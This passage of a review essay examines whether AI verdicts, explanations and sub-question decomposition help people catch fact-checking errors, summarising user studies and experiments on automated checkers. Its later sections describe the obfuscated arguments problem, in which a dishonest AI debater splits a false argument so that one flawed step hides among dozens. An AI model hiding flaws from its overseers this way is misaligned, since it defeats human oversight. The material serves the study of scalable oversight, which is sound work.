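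When people with only an explanation caught an error, the most common reason (40.7% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a Bronx cemetery. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues when the verdict is wrong.

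*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model. The researchers asked 162 Americans to check 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation. The model, GPT-OSS 20B, had made no mistakes, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong answers and used these for about 30% of the answers people saw. Each participant could consult the full article, three passages from it, or an AI's explanation of the answer.

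| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Implied accuracy when the AI was right | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Implied accuracy when the AI was wrong | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows, q1 and q0 in the earlier notation, follow from the two above them. With 70% of answers correct,

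share accepted = 0.7 · q1 + 0.3 · (1 − q0)

overall accuracy = 0.7 · q1 + 0.3 · q0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.3 − 0.6 · q0. For the explanations, this difference is 0.865 − 0.808, so q0 is about 0.41. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with explanations missed about twice as many errors as people with the full article.

The study's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer whether or not it was right. It still sometimes argued against wrong answers. An honest second checker should do less harm.

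Accuracy fell mainly on answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats to a species. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, the type of support made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for decomposition, which turns compound answers into simpler ones, though Irons and colleagues did not test decomposition.

### Journalists and crowdworkers

Expertise seems to offer some protection. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) gave eight news items to 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Participants rated each item, saw the rating of a simulated AI that was right on six of the eight, and rated it again. One version showed only the AI's rating, another added highlighted phrases and a readability score, and a third added a written explanation.

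With the AI's help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the 75% that the AI scored alone. The journalists' accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. Crowdworkers who had the written explanations did about as well as the journalists.

This is the best result for the verdict format in any of these experiments, but the conditions were favourable. People wrote the explanations, drawing on the fact-checking site Snopes. The researchers made the AI's two errors easier to notice by choosing stories that were clearly true or clearly false. Crowdworkers still followed the wrong ratings more than the journalists did. Only eight to ten journalists used each version, too few to show whether explanations help experts. A further analysis by Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, found that written explanations were associated with higher median accuracy but also a wider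 spread, so some people gained much less than others.

### With the evidence one click away

Many current chatbots show an explanation along with its sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people divide their attention between the two. They took eight claims from fact-checking websites and paired each with two evidence documents. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supplied a verdict, a certainty percentage and an explanation for each claim, and participants could open the documents on the same screen.

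The 208 participants, all native English speakers from an online recruitment platform, fell into three groups. One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which listed the phrases in the evidence that had raised or lowered its certainty. The third got only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone saw correct and incorrect verdicts, some with certainty above 50% and some below. For each claim, they chose either "use AI prediction" or "do more research", then ticked the sources of information they had based their decision on.

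| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened every evidence document | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Decisions based partly on evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Decisions based partly on the explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |

Overall, people relied on the evidence for 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation for 51.8%, the verdict for 41.1% and the certainty score for 31.0%. Only three people never opened a document. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, as few as 10–28% of people clicked, so putting the evidence on the same screen may make people much more likely to open it.

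People read less when they had an explanation, and the share who opened everything fell from 83% to a little over half. But they did not follow wrong predictions significantly more often. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied to particular passages make flaws easier to spot, and some participants described catching the AI's errors that way. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect, since the researchers had planned its size around a medium one.

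Explaining the uncertainty did not change reliance either. Some participants used the explanations to decide when to be wary, while others found them contradictory. For example, one explanation concerned the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. The heading of one document denied that a professor had said this. The explanation treated the denial as evidence against the claim, which raised the model's certainty that the claim was false. But it also treated the words "will never generate" from the same sentence as agreeing with the claim, which lowered that certainty. A reader would need to notice that the sentence quoted the claim only to reject it.

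The bare percentage had more influence. People used the AI's prediction 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. But the researchers had balanced certainty against correctness across the eight claims, so half of the high-certainty predictions were wrong and the percentage was no guide to whether the AI was right.

The study's design limits what can be concluded from it. In a pilot, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false, but participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim to draw attention to the AI. The new question doesn't record whether people judged the claim true or false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reprints the results, reasonably calls the use of wrong predictions over-reliance. However,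 the remaining 64% is not the share of errors that people caught, because someone who picked "do more research" may have thought the AI was probably right.

Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show that access reduces over-reliance, only that over-reliance was moderate when people had it. The researchers also hid the names of the sources and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. Some people then judged credibility by whether a document contained statistics.

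Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more also followed it more (r = 0.43), but the reported correlation within each of the three groups is negative. The groups had similar average levels of trust, so at least one of these correlations must be a mistake, and they should be set aside.

### Model confidence and certainty of evidence

The percentage in this experiment came from the probabilities that the model gave to three labels: true, false and not enough information. The researchers measured how evenly it spread them, using entropy:

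uncertainty = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an uncertainty of 0.39. A near-even split of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10. The formula has no term for how many studies exist, how well they were run, or whether two documents repeat the same source. These factors affect the score only if they affect the model's choice of label.

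Certainty of evidence, which GRADE rates, concerns the studies themselves, so it can be low when model confidence is high. A checker could be 97% confident that the evidence on the side effects of masks is of very low certainty, and it would be right. Conversely, a model's confidence may be low even though several large trials of a drug agree, because the claim uses an unfamiliar brand name.

Low model confidence and weak evidence call for different responses from an overseer. If the model's confidence is low, someone should check its work, and a better model or a careful reader may settle the question. If the evidence is weak, more checking won't help, and the honest verdict is that nobody knows yet. An overseer who sees only "70%" can't tell which problem they have.

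A confidence score can still be useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of verdicts with a score of 70% are right. An overseer could then spend more time on low-scoring claims, but the score would not show which part of the reasoning had gone wrong. Jain and colleagues also found that people relied too much on the AI when shown labels and confidence scores, but not when shown only search results and excerpts. Later trials address whether readers do better with labels that grade the evidence.

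### What professional fact-checkers ask for

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in the summer of 2024. Several did not know how tools calculated confidence scores or how to interpret them. The director of a Polish organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish fact-checker said that a percentage without an explanation would make him more sceptical. He wanted to know the reason for the doubt, for example that a key report came from a scientist with a record of retracted papers.

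They also wanted to repeat the check themselves, which required knowing which sources the tool consulted, what search terms it used, and why it treated each document as relevant. They preferred primary sources, such as court records and official statistics, to news reports about them. If the tool pointed to the exact passage or moment in a video, they could verify it quickly and show it to readers. They wanted to know what information was missing so that they could ask an expert.

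Many of the claims that fact-checking organisations deal with are partly true. Some organisations therefore do a small decomposition in the verdict itself, by writing sentences that specify which parts of the claim are true and which are not.

They disagreed about whether an explanation must describe what the model did. Some would accept a simplified account that readers could follow. One American journalist worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology", in which case a list of steps would give false reassurance. A decomposed check raises the same worry if the AI writes its sub-questions after reaching a verdict.

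Warren and colleagues did not test whether a tool that met these preferences would help anyone catch more errors. A score can also reassure experts. An Indian fact-checker who was half sure an image was AI-generated said a tool's high score made him more confident.

### Speed, and the errors that get through

A verdict with an explanation works best when the AI is right. On claims the AI judged correctly, people given both were 87% accurate in the experiment by Si and colleagues and about 98% accurate in the one by Irons and colleagues. Some of that accuracy came from simply agreeing with the AI. If ChatGPT had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, those with explanations would have scored about 84% and those with passages about 78%, even though the passages helped people catch more errors.

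Speed is a more substantial advantage, because an overseer with a long queue may never reach the end of it. At the pace of Si and colleagues' participants, someone reading explanations gets through 59 claims in an hour and catches about 4.6 of ChatGPT's errors, while someone reading passages gets through 24 and catches 2.8. An overseer therefore catches more errors per hour with explanations, the weaker format, but also overturns about six correct verdicts in that time.

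The same calculation gives a different result for Irons and colleagues' participants. Those who read explanations would catch about 17 errors an hour, and those who read passages about 26. The main reason is probably that three paragraphs from one article are much quicker to read than ten paragraphs from across Wikipedia. The advantage of explanations over passages therefore depends on how well the passages are selected.

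Decomposed checks therefore need to be tested against well-chosen passages as well as explanations. In these two experiments, readers of explanations caught only 35–41% of the AI's errors, while readers of passages caught 54% in one and about 81% in the other, without anyone dividing the claim into sub-questions. To justify the extra work, sub-questions would have to help people catch more errors than the same evidence presented without them, in about the same time.

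## What splitting a claim does to an automated check

When an AI checks a claim by splitting it into sub-questions, it usually writes both the questions and the answers. An overseer can reject a wrong answer but may never notice a missing question. Researchers have studied the effect of splitting by itself, comparing the accuracy of automated checkers with and without it when no person oversees the result.

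### Literal and implied sub-questions

In January 2021 a Facebook post said that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before President Biden ordered all federal vehicles to be electric. Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, included it in ClaimDecomp, a set of 1,200 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For each claim, freelancers read the fact-checkers' summary of their reasons and wrote down the yes-or-no questions it dealt with. They divided this claim into three:

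1. Did Pelosi buy $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before Biden signed an order about electric vehicles? Unknown.
2. Does the order require all federal vehicles to be electric? Unknown.
3. Were the purchases improper insider trading? No.

The first two questions are literal, and anyone could write them from the wording of the post. The third is implied, because the post never mentions insider trading but a reader would take it as an accusation of insider trading.

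Chen and colleagues found about two literal questions and one implied question per claim. Most implied questions required knowledge of the subject (39%) or of the background to the claim (38%). Others were about what the speaker was hinting at (17%) or tested a statistic (7%), for example "Does the country with the most gun deaths also have the highest rate?"

A small language model trained on these questions reproduced 74% of the literal ones but only 18% of the implied ones. When it could also read the fact-checkers' summary, the figures rose to 95% and 50%. Today's models would surely do better, but part of the difficulty would remain because people often don't know what to ask until they have seen some evidence, and the freelancers had a finished fact-check to work from. Chen and colleagues suggest alternating between searching and writing questions.

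### Four ways to damage a claim

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked at texts that an automated checker had judged correctly as a whole and incorrectly after splitting. They found four kinds of error:

| Error | Original text | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron | The cancellations, without the reason |
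| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882 | A claim about "the bacterium", which could be any bacterium |
| Over-decomposition | A chatbot's paragraph on the troubles of a Russian fighter jet | A long list that includes "I am an AI language model" |
| Altered meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank | Neither man founded the World Bank |

The last error could lead a checker to approve a false claim, because the checker would find good evidence for every part. An overseer who compares the parts with the original should notice this error, but omission is harder to see. If a checker drops "because fewer people were swimming" from the claim about the pool, the rest is true and looks complete.

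To measure how splitting affects accuracy, Hu and colleagues built a checker that splits a text into parts, searches for evidence on each part, scores how well the evidence supports it, and combines the scores. They tested several verifiers, the models that do the scoring, with three splitting methods. VeriScore keeps only parts that someone could verify, FActScore breaks a text into the smallest facts it can, and Wice falls between the two. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

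| Texts and verifier | Not split | VeriScore | Wice | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, two of the three methods helped AlignScore, the weaker verifier, by about two points. All three hurt MiniCheck, by three to nine points. Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off:

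accuracy without splitting = A(whole) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(parts) × (1 − E)

Here A is how often the verifier is right when nothing else goes wrong, e is the chance that a single search returns misleading evidence, and E is the combined chance of an error in the split or in any of the searches. Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If splitting raises a weak verifier's A from 60% to 75%, the checker's accuracy rises from 57% to 64%. If it raises a strong verifier's A from 85% to 90%, accuracy falls from 81% to 77%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure e or E, so the formula is only a plausible account of their results.

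The best number of parts also depends on the text's length. In one experiment, GPT-4o split 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, assembled from Bing Chat answers, into fixed numbers of parts. The checker's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls when it misses supported texts or accepts unsupported ones. On single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 for the whole sentence to 0.85 for nine parts. On nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six parts, then dropped back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of parts was no higher than the number of sentences.

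Reviewing and correcting the parts restores much of the accuracy lost by splitting. When a model reviewed FActScore's parts for the four errors and rewrote them, accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly better than without splitting. An overseer might get a similar benefit from reading the sub-questions before any of the answers.

The verifiers in these experiments are old, so a current model should gain less from splitting a short claim. This may not hold for people. If non-experts resemble weak verifiers and experts resemble strong ones, splitting would help non-experts more, but that is a guess based on experiments on software.

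### Which text to split

Splitting a claim produces a list of its parts, which doesn't show what the claim leaves out. Zhang (2026) measured the consequences in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. An AI judge received a question, a reference answer and a second answer, and labelled the second answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. One version of the judge split the second answer into claims and looked for each in the reference. Another split the reference and checked whether the second answer covered each part. A holistic version assessed the second answer as a whole against a short list of criteria. The instructions were about equally detailed, and every version of a given judge used the same model and received the same texts.

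On a set of questions called ASQA, half of the answers were copies of the reference and half left out part of it. The judges labelled this share correctly:

| Judge | Splits the answer | Splits nothing | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

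When GPT-4.1 split the answer, it recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete, because every claim in them checked out. When it split the reference, it recognised 87% of them. Splitting both gave an overall accuracy of 80.3%, lower than splitting the reference alone.

The results differed on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions that contradict the reference. Judges that split the answer were right 96–98% of the time, compared with 93–97% for holistic judges. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four models.

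The ranking depends on whether a correct but incomplete answer counts as an error. Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine of this kind. By those labels, splitting the answer did best, by one or two answers, and splitting the reference did worst. Judges that split the reference also objected too often. In a further test on answers written by AI models, they accepted only 16–38% of the full answers, although some of those were probably incomplete.

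Many misleading claims are true in every part but mislead by omission. A checker that listed the facts in the council's annual report would be more likely to mention the dates of the fall in swimming, but it would also mention dozens of facts irrelevant to the claim.

### Questions that assume part of the answer

*If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example of a false claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. An AI may turn it into the question "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" The question assumes that a Bollywood film won and that there were Oscars that year (the first ceremony was in 1929). The paper's method rewrites such a question as a series of questions. Was there an Oscar in 1928? If so, did a Bollywood film win it? If so, which film won?

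They tested the method with three differently worded prompts. Averaged over the prompts, balanced accuracy was:

| | No questions | Ordinary questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical claims | 74.6% | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| Wikipedia claims | 76.8% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

Nearly all of the gain came from asking questions at all, though Roy Dipta and Ferraro describe removing assumptions from the questions as a consistent improvement. On the Wikipedia claims, rewriting the questions lowered the score by half a point. They also didn't check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of assumptions, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much harm a loaded question does.

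The Wikipedia claims come from the same collection on which splitting had hurt MiniCheck. One likely reason for the better result here is that the model read the questions alongside the whole claim and then judged the claim itself, whereas Hu and colleagues' checker judged the parts separately and combined the scores by formula. Another likely reason is that Roy Dipta and Ferraro supplied the evidence, so splitting added no extra searches.

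Having an AI answer the questions before the final judgement often lowered accuracy, probably because wrong answers misled the model that made the judgement. An overseer who reads the AI's answers before the evidence could be misled in the same way.

### Training a model to split claims

Most methods use instructions and a few examples to tell a model how to split a claim. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) instead trained a small model with seven billion parameters on 5,464 claims. The model generated several sets of questions for each claim and learned from the sets that scored best on seven measures.

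One measure tests whether each question was necessary. A second AI tries to reach a verdict from all the answers, then tries again with one answer removed. A question scores 1 if the verdict is right only with its answer, 0.5 if it is right either way, 0 if it is wrong either way, and -1 if it is right only without the answer. The whole set gets the score of its lowest-scoring question. Another measure gives higher scores to sets whose answers are enough to recover the correct verdict without the evidence, which would matter to an overseer who reads little besides the answers.

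| Method, all with the same base model | Nine familiar benchmarks | Two unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning without set questions | 83.3% | 68.5% |
| Eight earlier splitting methods | 75.2–81.9% | 60.9–67.0% |
| Trained to split | 86.3% | 69.8% |

All eight earlier methods did worse than a bare verdict on the familiar benchmarks. One of them, ProgramFC, scored 77.3% and is the checker people oversee in the next section's experiment. Training reversed this result. Without the score for necessary questions, the trained model lost 4.8 points on the unfamiliar benchmarks but only 0.1 on the familiar ones.

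Some of the gain may come from training, since the verdict-only model wasn't trained on these claims. Roy Dipta and colleagues also gave every method the evidence in advance, and they didn't test whether people could use the questions to find mistakes. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) also found a gain, though, in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. They trained a splitter that produced about 8 parts per text, compared with 23 for FActScore. Its F1 score was 71.8%, two points above the best method that used only instructions.

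### Putting the answers back together

If a checker has a 90% chance of answering each of five sub-questions correctly, and its errors are independent, the chance that it answers all five correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Errors often have a common cause. For example, the same model may answer all five questions from the same misdated document. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared problem makes all five answers wrong, and that other errors are independent and leave each answer 90% reliable overall. Each answer must then be right 0.90/0.95 = 94.7% of the time when the shared problem doesn't occur, and the overall chance that all five are right is 0.95 × 0.947⁵, or 72%.

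| | Independent errors | Half of each answer's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers right | 59% | 72% | 90% |
| At least three wrong | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All five wrong | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

Shared errors therefore make it more likely that every answer is right, but also much more likely that most are wrong. An overseer who is reassured when five answers agree is assuming that their errors are independent.

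The effect of these errors on the verdict depends on the rule for recombining the answers. If every part must hold, and the checker judges each part correctly 90% of the time with independent errors, a true claim with five parts passes only 59% of the time. A five-part claim with one false part passes 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁴), because the checker must miss the false part and get the other four right. The rule therefore catches most false claims but rejects 41% of true ones, and splitting claims into more parts increases that share.

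Softer rules forgive some errors. Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean because a single mistaken score can decide the verdict if the lowest score counts. Magomere and colleagues require every part of a sentence to hold when they test their splitter, but they tried the geometric mean as one way of scoring it in training. For four parts that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.1, with 0.5 as the pass mark, the rules disagree:

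| Rule | Combined score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.10 | Unsupported |
| Harmonic mean | 0.35 | Unsupported |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | Supported |
| Ordinary average | 0.74 | Supported |

Even the harmonic mean can go badly wrong with many parts. FActScore split the Bing Chat answers into 58 parts on average, and the share of supported answers that GPT-4o-mini recognised fell from 84% to 17%. (MiniCheck, which had rejected most of these long answers when it saw them whole, went from 23% to 87%, but it also accepted many more unsupported ones.)

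Chen and colleagues tried another rule, which scores a claim by the share of its parts that hold. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into six equal bands to match PolitiFact's six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true". On 50 claims with human-written questions and answers, the rule gave the right label 29% of the time, compared with 23% for always choosing the most common label. It was usually off by about one label, and its accuracy rose to 45% when one of the researchers removed irrelevant questions.

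The rule's main flaw is that it gives every question the same weight. For the pool claim, if the checker asks only "Did visits fall?", two of the three parts hold and the verdict is "mostly true", even though the part that fails is the point of the post. The rule also counts questions phrased in the negative in the wrong direction.

Weighted judgement avoids both problems by letting a person or a model decide how much each answer matters. It suits claims that mix facts with insinuations, and guideline panels already use it to weigh outcomes that have been rated with GRADE. However, the last step is again a judgement about the whole claim, so it can go wrong in the same ways as an end-to-end verdict, though the overseer can compare it with the individual answers.

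### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The obfuscated arguments problem arises when someone can choose the steps of an argument to hide a flaw. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports that it arose when people debated physics problems before a human judge. Debaters often knew that their opponent's answer was wrong but couldn't say which step contained the flaw.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has published them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and gives two reasons: it has no prime factor smaller than some number X, and none larger than X. One of these must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which would be able to find the factors. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell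 from honest ones.)

An AI can defend any false answer by picking a statement with an even chance of being true, then asserting both the statement and that it implies the answer. Exactly one of these assertions is false. Splitting each assertion the same way gives four steps, one of them false, then eight, and so on. After six rounds there are 64 steps, with only one false. An overseer who checks six at random has a 9% chance of finding the false step. Otherwise, all six will be true.

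Some honest arguments also need dozens of steps, so rejecting every long argument would not be a good solution. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or if it would still hold with a few flaws. Most claims on social media split into a handful of parts, and an overseer can check them all. The problem becomes serious for a long research report, or for a checker that splits one answer into 58 claims.

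### Evidence that is not independent

*AI safety via debate* and similar proposals mostly treat recombination as logic, so that a claim follows if all its parts hold. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* objects that the answers to hard sub-questions are often probabilities that depend on one another, which existing methods cannot combine satisfactorily.

Its example is a set of ten research papers, each of which gives some evidence that a new AI system isn't secretly working against its developers. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of safety start out even and each result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten rest on one assumption and add nothing to each other, the odds are 3 to 1. Treating the papers as independent can therefore greatly overstate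 the odds of safety, even if every paper is correct about its own uncertainty.

An overseer can spot some of these links, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others are hidden because the same AI model wrote all the papers or the reviewers share blind spots. Results can also be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent. Asking an AI to choose the few most important papers simplifies the sum, but then the overseer has to trust the choice.

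Two partial remedies account for links between pieces of evidence or between statements, but only links that somebody has noticed. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which pieces of evidence depend on which, with probabilities attached. Barnes and Christiano have debaters state each probability assuming that their opponent's earlier answers are true. If two statements can't both be true, a debater can give the first a 50% chance and the second a 0% chance given the first. Rating each separately at 50% and multiplying would suggest a 25% chance that both are true.

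### Replies to the obfuscated arguments problem

One reply is to make the AI write out its entire argument in steps that people can judge, so that it can't hide a flaw. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, still divides a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the 64-step argument, the estimator can give every step a 98% chance of being true. A prover that doesn't know where the false step is can't reliably point to a wrong probability, so it gains nothing from the argument.

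*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover that uses a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover is sure of winning only if the argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. A chain of 64 independent steps is not stable, because the conclusion is certain if every step is certain but only 27% likely if each step is 98% likely. The method therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The mathematical proof assumes that people judge the final, simplest questions reliably.

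The stability condition also suggests that, for an ordinary overseer, a good split is one where the conclusion can survive a few wrong answers. If five answers are each 90% reliable and their errors are independent, a conclusion that needs all five to be right is 59% reliable, while one that needs any three is 99% reliable. The 99% falls to 95% if half of each answer's errors have a common cause, as in the earlier example, so the overseer still has to ask where the answers came from.

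## An experiment in which readers check the AI's steps one by one

The experiments on software did not test what happens when a person reads the sub-questions. He et al. ran the most direct test of this so far. They gave 233 people ten claims to check with an AI's help, and varied whether people saw only the AI's verdict or also worked through its steps. Everyone had the same documents to read, so the comparison isolates the effect of the sub-questions.

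### A checker that writes its steps as a program

The AI was a version of ProgramFC, which Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, built around three kinds of instruction. "Question" asks for a fact, "Verify" tests a simple statement, and "Predict" combines the results with AND, OR and NOT. A language model writes the program. For the claim that Canada is the birthplace of both James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar*, it looks like this:

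1. Verify that James Cameron was born in Canada.
2. Ask who directed *Interstellar*.
3. Verify that this person was born in Canada.
4. Predict "true" only if both statements hold.

A second model then carries out the steps in order and can use the answer from one step in the next, which helps it search. Christopher Nolan's name isn't in the claim, so a search using the claim's words may miss the page about him, but by the third step the model is searching for Nolan by name.

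Pan and colleagues compared this with having the second model judge each claim in one go. On claims that took four steps of reasoning, with the evidence supplied, the F1 score rose from 58.1 to 66.8 out of 100. On the simpler set that He and colleagues later used, where the checker had to find its own evidence, it rose from 63.7 to 68.1. Splitting helped most when the second model was small. (With a newer model, as the previous section's comparison of splitting methods showed, ProgramFC did worse than a bare verdict.)

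### Four versions of the task

He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the steps and a smaller model, flan-t5-xl, answer them. Each of the ten claims came from a collection based on Wikipedia and had three sub-facts. For example, checking one claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services means checking whether it is a treaty, whether its purpose is to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and whether all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. The AI was right on seven of the ten claims, close to its 67.7% accuracy on the 1,127 three-part claims from which the researchers drew them.

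Participants first judged the evidence for themselves and could answer "uncertain". They then saw the AI's verdict and had to settle on true or false. There were four groups:

- **Verdict only** (54 people). They read all the documents on one page, judged the whole claim, and then saw the AI's verdict.
- **Steps shown** (60). They did the same, but the verdict came with the AI's three sub-facts and its answer to each.
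- **Steps judged first** (62). They judged each sub-fact against its own three documents. They then saw the verdict, with the AI's answers and their own.
- **Documents rated too** (57). They also rated how useful each document was for its sub-fact.

(The paper gives the sizes of the middle two groups the other way round, but its percentages only work with these.)

The first group worked under better conditions than most users of an end-to-end checker. They had read the evidence and formed a view before the AI could influence them, so the sub-questions were compared against a strong baseline.

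### Less accurate with every addition

| | Verdict only | Steps shown | Steps judged first | Documents rated too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 80% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| RSR | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy on the seven claims the AI got right | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Accuracy on the three claims the AI got wrong | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |

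The last two rows, q1 and q0 in the earlier notation, are averages of the accuracy that He and colleagues report for each claim. The AI alone scored 70%, which readers could have matched by accepting all its answers. Only the verdict-only group did better, by less than one percentage point. That group was significantly more accurate than the other three.

RAIR, the share of cases in which readers who started out wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, did not differ significantly between groups. RSR, the share in which readers who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong, differed significantly between groups, and was higher in the verdict-only and steps-judged groups than in the other two.

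The readers let through about two thirds of the AI's errors, despite a reassuring RSR of 0.73. RSR leaves out cases where the reader's own first answer was wrong, which were probably more than half of the cases on these three claims. Wrong first answers were therefore probably a bigger problem than readers abandoning correct ones.

Showing the AI's steps without asking readers to judge them seems to have been the worst choice for catching errors. He and colleagues suggest that the steps gave readers a false sense of understanding, a known problem with AI explanations. They also write that people who saw the steps agreed with the AI significantly more often, but their own pairwise comparisons show no significant difference between the 83% and the 80%. The fall in RSR is better evidence of over-reliance.

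The researchers expected people to read more carefully if they rated the documents. Instead, the group that rated them reported significantly higher mental demand than all the other groups, more frustration than the verdict-only group, and less confidence in their answers. They also judged the sub-facts less accurately than people who hadn't rated anything. The group that judged the steps without rating documents also had lower accuracy, but overload is a less likely explanation for it because their mental demand was not significantly higher.

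### Did judging the steps help when the AI was wrong?

He and colleagues conclude that a stepwise check can outperform a verdict when the AI's advice is misleading. The averages don't support this. Verdict-only readers gave the right answer on 55 of 162 occasions when the AI was wrong (34.0%), and readers who judged the steps did so on 64 of 186 (34.4%). The claim-by-claim results are more informative:

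| | Verdict only | Steps shown | Steps judged first | Documents rated too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1: true, AI said false | 33% | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| Claim 6: false, AI said true | 9% | 8% | 26% | 25% |
| Claim 7: false, AI said true | 59% | 50% | 63% | 44% |
| Four true claims the AI got right | 86% | 83% | 75% | 76% |
| Three false claims the AI got right | 88% | 89% | 86% | 73% |

Claim 6, about where a species of moth lives and how long its wings are, gives the strongest support for having readers judge the steps. Almost everyone in the verdict-only group accepted the AI's error, while a quarter of those who judged the steps rejected it. On claim 7, about a group of American emigrants, the gain is too small to mean much. On claim 1, about the renaming of the company Orient Express, the verdict-only group did better, by slightly more than the step-judging group did on claim 6. The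 differences on claims 1 and 6 would each arise by chance about one time in fifty, which is not strong evidence when there are ten claims to choose from.

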